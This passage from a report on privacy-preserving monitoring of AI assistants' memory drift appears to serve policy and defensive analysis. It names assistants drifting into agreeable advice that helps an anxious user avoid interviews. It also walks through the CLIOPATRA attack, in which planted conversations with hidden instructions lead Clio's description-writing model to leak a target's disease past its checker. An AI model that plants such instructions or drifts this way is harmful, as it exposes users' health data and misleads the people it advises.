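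The checker's output correctly stated that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and sex were common demographic details, and that the symptoms and conditions were generic. A description of fifty patients of the same age and sex with a history of lung cancer would be fairly harmless if all fifty existed. But the checker's only input is the description, which doesn't show that 49 of the patients are fake. Its high score in Anthropic's own tests came largely from examples with obvious private details inserted, and detecting those is a different problem from detecting one real patient among fake ones.

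Anthropic's staff might notice a strange description even if software accepts it, so Annamalai and colleagues also tested a disguised version that hides the disease in a description of an ordinary request. With Claude models, the disguise barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 26% to 25%. The researchers report no test of whether human reviewers would have caught the disguised version.

### What the Imperial College audit tested

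The strongest evidence that anonymous summaries protect the people in them comes from Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the full set of descriptions that Anthropic planned to publish. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, but could not identify any users.

Anthropic set a fairly demanding standard for this audit. In its threat model, which lists the attacks the system should withstand, the attacker is a competent outsider who knows how Clio works, can search anything public and has the most capable AI models. The attacker succeeds by linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, or exposing a small group or an organisation. Narrowing a description to twenty real people can count as a success if the subject is sensitive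 enough, such as ending a relationship. Learning that some Claude users are looking for jobs doesn't count, because a huge number of people are.

The auditors linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. They couldn't connect the project to any particular user, so Anthropic did not regard this as a breach. It still plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, change how Claude writes descriptions so that they keep fewer distinctive phrases, and test future releases with the auditors' linking method.

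The audit and the attack don't contradict each other. The Imperial team examined descriptions of conversations that had already taken place, so they could not plant any. Their result is good evidence that an outsider who reads the published data will not find Ines in it, but little evidence about whether an attacker who planted conversations beforehand could.

### How hard it would be to plant conversations

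Anthropic judged that planting conversations was possible but far too difficult to be worth the likely reward. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough group to pass the minimum, and get past automated and human review.

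Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument. Outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and use it to plant conversations. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not a person with the advantages of both. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) invites more researchers to register their interest, so more people may gain this knowledge. The critics also cite Anthropic's own reports of malicious users who send Claude enormous numbers of messages, and argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than any who seems likely today.

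Random sampling is probably a better defence than the critics acknowledge. If the provider samples one conversation in 800, the target's conversation has only a 0.125% chance of being included. Even if the attack worked on 2% of sampled conversations, its overall chance of success against a chosen conversation would be about one in 40,000. The attacker would also have to plant about 39,200 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and a stalker or blackmailer would have easier methods.

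The changes that would reveal more drift would also weaken these defences. The table uses the same invented figures as before. One conversation in 800 is sampled, and each instance has 20 conversations a month. The table also assumes that a drifting instance shows its fault in every conversation, and that the model writing each description reads at most 50 summaries from the group.

| Minimum group size | Drifting instances needed to form a visible group | Conversations an attacker must plant | Chance that the model reads the target's summary |
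|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 7,200 | 100% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 39,200 | 100% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 79,200 | 50% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 399,200 | 10% |

Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums would therefore force an attacker to plant more conversations and make the attack less reliable. Analysing every conversation would reveal smaller groups, but it would also guarantee that the target's conversation was included, so 49 planted conversations would be enough if the minimum group size were 50. Among so many conversations, the planted ones might still not be grouped with the target's, and nobody has tested the attack at that scale.

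A provider looking for drift could keep the results to itself so that outsiders such as Ines's manager couldn't read them, but its own employees would remain a risk. An employee who could see the results but not the conversations would know the question, the sampling period and the minimum size from the start. Anthropic's threat model excludes internal use of the system, so the Imperial audit is no reassurance about that case.

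### Descriptions written from noisy keywords

When Annamalai and colleagues reported their attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough without a mathematical guarantee. Urania, Google's alternative to Clio, provides one. Kairouz helped develop Urania, so he isn't a neutral judge of the two systems, but the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

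Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe how it works.

1. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups. It adds enough noise that no single conversation can move a centre in a revealing way. Each conversation then joins the group with the nearest centre.
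3. The software adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is too small.
4. A model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
5. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation or summary.

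An instruction hidden in a planted conversation can't reach the last model, because that model receives only words from the fixed list. The privacy guarantee also holds regardless of how the models behave.

Formal protection had drawbacks in tests on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified Clio without formal protection. The table gives the total ε used for the centres, the keyword counts, the group sizes and the choice of the keyword list.

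| Total ε | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | – |
| 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | About 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | – |
| 5 | 8% | About 300 |

Even an ε of 5 is a weak guarantee, since it allows one conversation to multiply the probability of a published result by up to 148. Stricter settings are more practical for larger collections, because the noise stays the same size while the real counts grow, but this helps common topics much more than rare ones.

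The drop between 17 and 14 is especially worrying for anyone looking for drift. The number of groups fell by only 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

Other models preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both systems scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The simplified Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because the keyword list did not contain "Russian". Liu and colleagues suspect that models favor broad categories because they seem comprehensive, and that people would be more likely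 to notice the missing detail.

### How Urania fared against the attack

Liu and colleagues first tried a mild attack, in which a simple program guessed from the published descriptions whether one medical conversation was among 100 invented ones. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania, so both systems looked fairly safe. *CLIOPATRA* later attacked a similar copy of Clio far more successfully because its attacker planted conversations instead of only reading the results.

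Annamalai and colleagues then ran their attack on a version of Urania they had simplified in the attacker's favour. Its keyword list contained every possible disease, and the system described groups of any size. They also chose privacy settings so weak that the mathematical guarantee provides almost no protection.

| Models | Correct diseases, Clio | Correct diseases, Urania at ε = 50 | Correct diseases, Urania at ε = 25 |
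|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |

At ε = 25, an attacker who read a disease in a description would be wrong about half the time or more. This is partly because Urania's noise adds diseases that nobody in the group mentioned, and the attacker can't tell them from real ones.

The noise would also hinder an honest inspector. If the keywords for a small group were "interview", "anxiety" and "avoidance", the inspector could not tell whether any assistant had encouraged avoidance or the noise had added the word. In a large group, the real keywords would outnumber the false ones.

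### Concepts chosen in advance

Razeghi's DP-SPIN adds noise to the total weight of each concept in a list fixed in advance. It then releases a "semantic plan", typically the ten concepts with the largest noisy totals. The model that writes the report receives only this plan. A separate program rejects any report that mentions a concept outside the plan or makes a comparison that the numbers don't support.

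This prevents a model from inventing a trend, but it doesn't ensure that the report includes every real one. In one experiment, Razeghi added a rare concept to the list and mixed a few records that expressed it into the private data. The concept seldom reached the plan when only a few records contained it. Razeghi warns that a report can pass every check and still omit something in the data.

For rare concepts, the cut-off at ten can matter more than the noise. If the tenth most common concept has a total weight of 100, then at ordinary settings a concept with a weight of 5 has almost no chance of appearing. A provider worried about drift could add the concept "assistant encourages avoidance" and always publish its noisy total, whatever its rank. If the software has already added noise to every total, publishing this one causes no further privacy loss.

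The limit on each user's contribution would still make the bad advice hard to detect. Suppose that each person's conversations can add at most 1 to all the totals combined, and that Ines's assistant gives the bad advice in one of her 20 monthly conversations. She would add at most 0.05 to the total for avoidance. With ε = 1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the total has to exceed about 3.9 to raise an alarm. Reaching that level would take about 78 people like Ines, even if the software classified every conversation correctly. Raising the limit wouldn't help, because the noise needed to protect each person would grow in proportion.

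### What remains of an unusual conversation

In the earlier example, Clio placed Ines's June conversation in a group of 640 about withdrawing from job interviews. A filter for health details would remove the mention of her anxiety. A much higher minimum group size could merge the group into general career advice. Urania might describe the group with the words "interview" and "career", and DP-SPIN would not mention it unless somebody had already put the fault on the list. Each of these protections would make Ines harder to identify, but would also make it harder to notice that assistants are helping anxious people avoid things.

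This conflict is worst for free-text descriptions. Counting the answers to a fixed question, such as whether the assistant encouraged avoidance, exposes much less, because the published result can't include a disease or an employer's name. Annamalai and colleagues say that such fixed categories, which OpenAI uses, would make it unlikely that an attacker could extract arbitrary details. But they suggest an attacker could still get around a minimum group size by planting conversations. If the minimum is 100 users, the attacker could create 99 accounts that all fall into a rare category and see whether the category appears. They haven't tried this on OpenAI's system. Adding noise to the counts would protect against this attack, since at ε = 1 the attacker could hardly distinguish 99 users from 100.

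Noisy counts of this kind would protect privacy with the smallest loss of useful detail. But before the provider could count the people affected by a fault, it would have to learn about the fault some other way, perhaps from a synthetic user or a volunteer's memory store.

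## What data-protection law allows

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, generally allows a provider to learn about a fault from real memory stores, even though this means using what people have told their assistants. It has no rule against checking an assistant for drift, and one of its principles gives providers a reason to check. But it makes some kinds of inspection much easier to justify than others, and it is strictest about information on sensitive subjects such as health, which many memory stores contain.

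Suppose Ines lives in Hamburg and has a personal account with an American provider. The GDPR applies under Article 3 because the company offers its service to people in the EU. Article 4 defines processing to include storing, consulting and automatically analysing her notes, so the law covers a scan even if no employee sees the results. The provider is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. If Ines used a work account, her employer would usually be the controller, and the provider couldn't decide on a scan by itself.

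### A legal ground for the scan

Under Article 6, the provider needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is the simplest, but it has to be specific and freely given, and Article 7 requires that Ines be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. Her contract with the provider could also be enough if she reports a fault and asks for a repair, because an engineer can't fix the fault without looking at some of her data. The contract is a weaker ground for a routine scan, because the assistant can run without the scan.

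To scan every user's stored memories, the provider would probably rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It would have to show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that users' interests and rights don't override it.

The provider can easily show a legitimate interest, since both it and Ines want an assistant that gives good advice, but it is harder to show that a scan is necessary, because the provider must consider less intrusive methods. A provider that hadn't tried testing with synthetic users would struggle to justify opening real users' memory stores. The best argument for a scan is that synthetic tests can't show which existing assistants have drifted.

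The balance with Ines's interests depends on how the inspection is designed. A program that asks her assistant test questions and sends the result only to her intrudes very little. An engineer would need evidence of a serious fault before reading her late-night chats, because that is highly intrusive. Ines could also object under Article 21, and the provider would have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds for continuing.

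Article 5(1)(d) strengthens the provider's case. It requires personal data to be accurate and the provider to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't. Loomba and Leong treat mistaken memories as an accuracy problem under this rule. The background process may have made Ines's profile inaccurate when it changed "prefers" to "needs". A program that looks for such edits would help the provider comply. The rule is less useful against notes that are true but harmful, such as the line saying that criticism upsets her.

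Under Article 5(1)(b), the provider also can't reuse the notes for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the user. The provider saved Ines's notes to personalize her assistant. Checking whether they have made its advice worse is closely related to that purpose, but searching them for evidence that she broke a rule is not. If checking for drift counts as a new purpose, Article 13(3) requires the provider to tell her before it starts.

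### The stricter rule for health information

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a scan that relies on them can satisfy Article 6 and still be illegal.

Ines's profile doesn't name an illness, but the GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health. A regulator might regard anxiety about work as an ordinary mood or as information about her health. The rules on health data might also cover her other notes. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on data that mixes sensitive and ordinary information, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains the ruling in its *Guidelines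 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026): a company must treat all of the data as sensitive if it can't process the parts separately.

This could affect many users, since over a third of the donors studied by Dash and colleagues had health information in their memories.

Belgium's regulator applied the distinction to a chatbot app in November 2026. According to the Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the company could rely on legitimate interests to train its models on ordinary conversations because training made the chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, users could reasonably expect it, and the company had safeguards. But the company needed explicit consent, which it didn't have, to train on sensitive conversations, including those from which someone could infer a person's health. The regulator gave it four months to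 comply, with a penalty of up to €2,000 a day after that if it didn't.

Checking for drift is also meant to improve answers, so the decision is encouraging for a provider that wants to scan ordinary notes. It does not support scanning notes about health without explicit consent.

Explicit consent would solve the legal problem. The provider could ask for it with a separate switch for drift checks when Ines turns memory on. It should not require her to accept the checks in order to use memory, because under Article 7 consent may be invalid if a company demands it for something its service doesn't need.

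A new exception might allow some scans without consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to let providers use sensitive data to detect and correct certain biases. The bias must be likely to harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymized data wouldn't be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

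The exception applies "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which fits a memory store quite well. But the amendment's explanatory text focuses on discrimination, for example in tools that assess applications for public permits. A provider could therefore use the exception more confidently to look for discrimination, such as worse advice for disabled users, than to look for assistants that agree with everybody.

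### How much to open, and how long to keep it

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits the provider to the data it needs. This favours opening records in stages, starting with only the notes that change the assistant's answers.

Before starting a large scan, the provider would almost certainly have to carry out an impact assessment. Article 35 requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and it lists large-scale use of health data as an example. The assessment should cover false alarms. If more than nine in ten flagged assistants were healthy, as in the earlier example, having staff open every flagged store would be hard to call proportionate. If the provider couldn't reduce a high risk, Article 36 would require it to consult the regulator before scanning.

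The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but Article 5(1)(e) lets the provider keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose of the processing requires. Checking for drift between January and June doesn't easily justify keeping monthly copies of every user's memory store for years. Encrypting the copies with a key that only the user holds would preserve the evidence without giving the provider an archive it can read.

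If the notes are on Ines's laptop, the EU's ePrivacy Directive also generally requires a company to get her consent before reading them, unless reading them is strictly necessary for a service she has requested.

The table shows how the GDPR would probably apply to five designs.

| Inspection | Likely legal ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ines turns on a check that reports only to her | Explicit consent | Keeping the choice separate and easy to reverse |
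| Ines complains and sends an engineer selected notes | Explicit consent | Notes about other people |
| Software checks every store and gives staff only totals | Legitimate interests | Health data needs an Article 9 exception |
| An engineer opens a store after an alert without asking | Legitimate interests | Health data, and the option of asking first |
| The provider keeps monthly copies of every store | Legitimate interests | It will never need most of them |

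### Rights that preserve evidence or destroy it

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Ines to a copy of her personal data, and Article 12 requires the provider to respond free of charge, normally within a month. The copy should include the generated profile, because conclusions about her are also personal data. If she had requested one copy in January and another in June, she could have seen the change from "prefers" to "needs" even if her settings page showed only a summary. The same right lets people obtain their data and donate it to researchers.

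If Ines first asked for her data in June, she would not recover a January profile that the background process had overwritten. The provider could also withhold details if disclosing them would harm someone else's rights, such as her manager's. The Article 20 right to transfer data to another company is narrower, because it covers only data that Ines provided and so probably excludes the conclusions that software drew from it.

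Erasing data can remove both a fault and the evidence of it. Under Article 17, Ines could have the line about criticism deleted along with the late-night chats behind it. Her assistant might improve, but an engineer could no longer reconstruct how it had drifted. The people who notice a harmful note are the most likely to delete it, so a later study of the remaining stores would underestimate how common such notes had been.

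Article 18 gives Ines a way to keep the evidence. If she disputes a note's accuracy, she can make the provider stop using it, without deleting it, while the provider investigates. She can also ask the provider to keep data that she needs for a legal claim, even if the provider no longer needs it. Under Article 16, she can have an incomplete profile completed with her own statement, such as "I still want to know when I'm avoiding something."

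### When a summary counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, which is much of the appeal of aggregate monitoring. The EDPB's draft guidelines explain how to decide whether information is anonymous. The board adopted them on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

Anonymity depends on who holds the information. A description may be anonymous to an outside researcher but not to the provider, which still has the conversations and may be able to work out whose they are. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying each person in it must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero.

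Under three tests the EDPB proposes, information is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. Information that fails a test needs further analysis but may still be anonymous.

The inference test matters most for group descriptions. One EDPB example is a staff survey in which a manager sees only totals. If everyone on the team took part and nobody gave a score above 3, the manager knows that each of them is critical. Similarly, if a provider reported that every assistant in a group of 60 had encouraged its user to avoid an interview, anyone who knew that Ines was in the group would learn what her assistant had told her. A minimum cluster size of 50 wouldn't prevent this.

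To decide whether an inference depends on one person's data, the EDPB suggests comparing the results with and without that person's data. For Ines, this means comparing the summary of the original data with one produced by the same process after everything about her is removed. If someone can draw the same conclusion about her from both summaries, the conclusion comes from general knowledge and doesn't count against the original summary. Differential privacy limits the difference between these two results. Urania's guarantee is not enough for this test because it covers only one conversation, while the comparison removes all of Ines's conversations.

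Under the EDPB's guidelines, a technique succeeds even if it works against just one person, but a correct guess doesn't count if the attacker can't tell it apart from wrong ones. These criteria help in judging Annamalai and colleagues' attack on Clio, which rarely worked on large collections but let the attacker know when it had. Urania's false keywords make it harder for an attacker to tell which guesses are correct.

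The attack matters legally only if someone is reasonably likely to carry it out, which Anthropic doubts. The EDPB accepts cost and effort as reasons to dismiss a method, but warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation. It also gives contracts less weight than legal prohibitions, so a contract that forbids researchers from identifying anyone can't make weak summaries anonymous.

Data-protection law applies to the process of producing a summary even if the summary is anonymous. Software has to read that Ines is anxious before it can leave this out. The EDPB treats that step as processing of personal data, which needs a legal ground under Article 6 and, for sensitive data, an exception under Article 9. Aggregate monitoring therefore faces the same problem with health information as a direct scan, although its safeguards make the rest of the legal argument easier.

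### Does the AI Act require monitoring?

The law usually doesn't require ordinary consumer assistants to be monitored. The AI Act's main monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others have uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness.

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging, and Article 19 requires them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires them to monitor a system after its release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law's definition of this monitoring, which includes reviewing experience from real use to check whether a system needs correcting. Article 73 requires providers to report serious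 incidents, including those that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, generally within 15 days.

The 2026 amendment, which postponed these duties, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The website *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for those uses and 12 months for regulated products, which moves the date for products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

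Ines's assistant is not high-risk merely because she asks it about a job interview. Annex III covers systems that employers use to select candidates, not general assistants that advise candidates. If the freight company used the same model in a product that ranks applicants, that product would probably be high-risk.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties could matter if memory made millions of assistants dangerously agreeable, but not if a single assistant drifted, because that is not a systemic risk.

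The amendment also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising most assistants whose provider built both the model and the application, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The office can demand access to such a system and order the company to keep data needed to judge whether it has complied with the AI Act. Such an order could preserve evidence in an investigation, but it wouldn't oblige the provider to look for drift.

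Where the AI Act requires monitoring, the provider has a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, which allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation. The provider still needs an exception to process sensitive data, because the Digital Omnibus leaves the GDPR intact apart from a few specific provisions.

### What regulators have decided so far

No European regulator appears to have decided whether a provider may read chats or memories to look for drift. Ireland's regulator has come closest to addressing memory. It leads GDPR supervision of many global technology companies, and in September 2026 it expected more cases about AI agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

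The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls training models on private messages obtained through agents and other personalized tools a serious intrusion that doesn't comply with the GDPR. On 4 December the commission announced that several companies had dropped plans for such training. It is concerned partly about the people who wrote the messages, who probably don't know that an agent is reading them. An engineer inspecting an agent's notes could expose the same people. If a user's agent had copied an email from her manager into its notes, her consent would not cover the manager's data. But the statement is about training, and the commission is still assessing other ways agents use data.

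A 2025 Court of Justice ruling bears on human review, such as OpenAI's use of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations. Constantin points out that, under the ruling, the company collecting the data must tell users who will receive it. The court judged this duty from the collector's position, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it by showing that the contractors couldn't identify anyone.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

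The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a provider usually doesn't need a specific legal ground to examine its users' memories, though state laws add some duties. Loomba and Leong note that saved memories can resemble an ordinary database of personal information, with obligations to let people see, correct and delete their data. California's privacy law also covers inferences that a company uses to profile a consumer, so it could apply to the memory "Ines needs reassurance" even if she never said so. Washington State's My Health My Data Act is closer to the GDPR's Article 9 because it generally requires consent to collect health information beyond what a requested service needs.

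Federal communications law mainly restricts outsiders. The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting messages but generally allows a party to a conversation to record it. A provider can argue that it is a party because it receives the user's chats. The Stored Communications Act limits when a provider may disclose messages to others but lets it access what it stores on its own service. Congress extended these protections to electronic messages in 1986, and how they apply to chatbots is still partly unsettled. California's wiretapping law is stricter and generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

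Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should have legal protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would limit court demands like those in the New York Times case. It wouldn't by itself stop a provider from reading memories, just as doctor-patient privilege doesn't stop a doctor from reading a patient's file.

Inspection by the provider could weaken a user's claim to confidentiality. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney–client privilege didn't protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant little reason to expect confidentiality. A law creating a privilege for conversations with AI would therefore need to specify whether users lose it when a provider checks their assistants for faults.

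After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has the same basic prohibition on using health data, so a British user's store would raise similar questions to Ines's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies skip the balancing test for a few purposes, including safeguarding vulnerable people. That might cover an urgent check on a child's assistant, but it probably wouldn't cover routine scans of all users' assistants.

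British law also prohibits intercepting messages without lawful authority. As in the United States, a provider can argue that it receives its users' chats rather than intercepting them.

### Law, contracts and company policy

Many of the limits on inspection come from companies' own choices or promises, not from privacy law. The GDPR doesn't set a minimum cluster size or require a provider to encrypt memories so that its own staff can't read them. Companies can change some of these protections without asking anyone.

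| Limit on the provider | Where it comes from | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Using health data requires explicit consent or another exception | GDPR, Article 9 | New legislation |
| Users must hear about a new purpose in advance | GDPR, Article 13(3) | New legislation |
| OpenAI keeps no conversations for some businesses | Contract | Agreement with the customer |
| Analysts using Clio for research can't see small groups | Anthropic's policy | A decision by Anthropic |
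| Confer's staff can't read stored chats | The software's design | A new version of the software |

If a provider breaks a privacy promise, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat the promise as deceptive, and a business customer can sue for breach of contract. Consumers have less bargaining power because the provider writes the terms and usually reserves the right to revise them. If a provider told Ines in January that no employee would read her memories, it might be able to notify her and change that policy by June. In Germany, it would still need a legal ground to read the memories it already had, and for any that revealed her health, it would also need an exception to the ban on processing health data.
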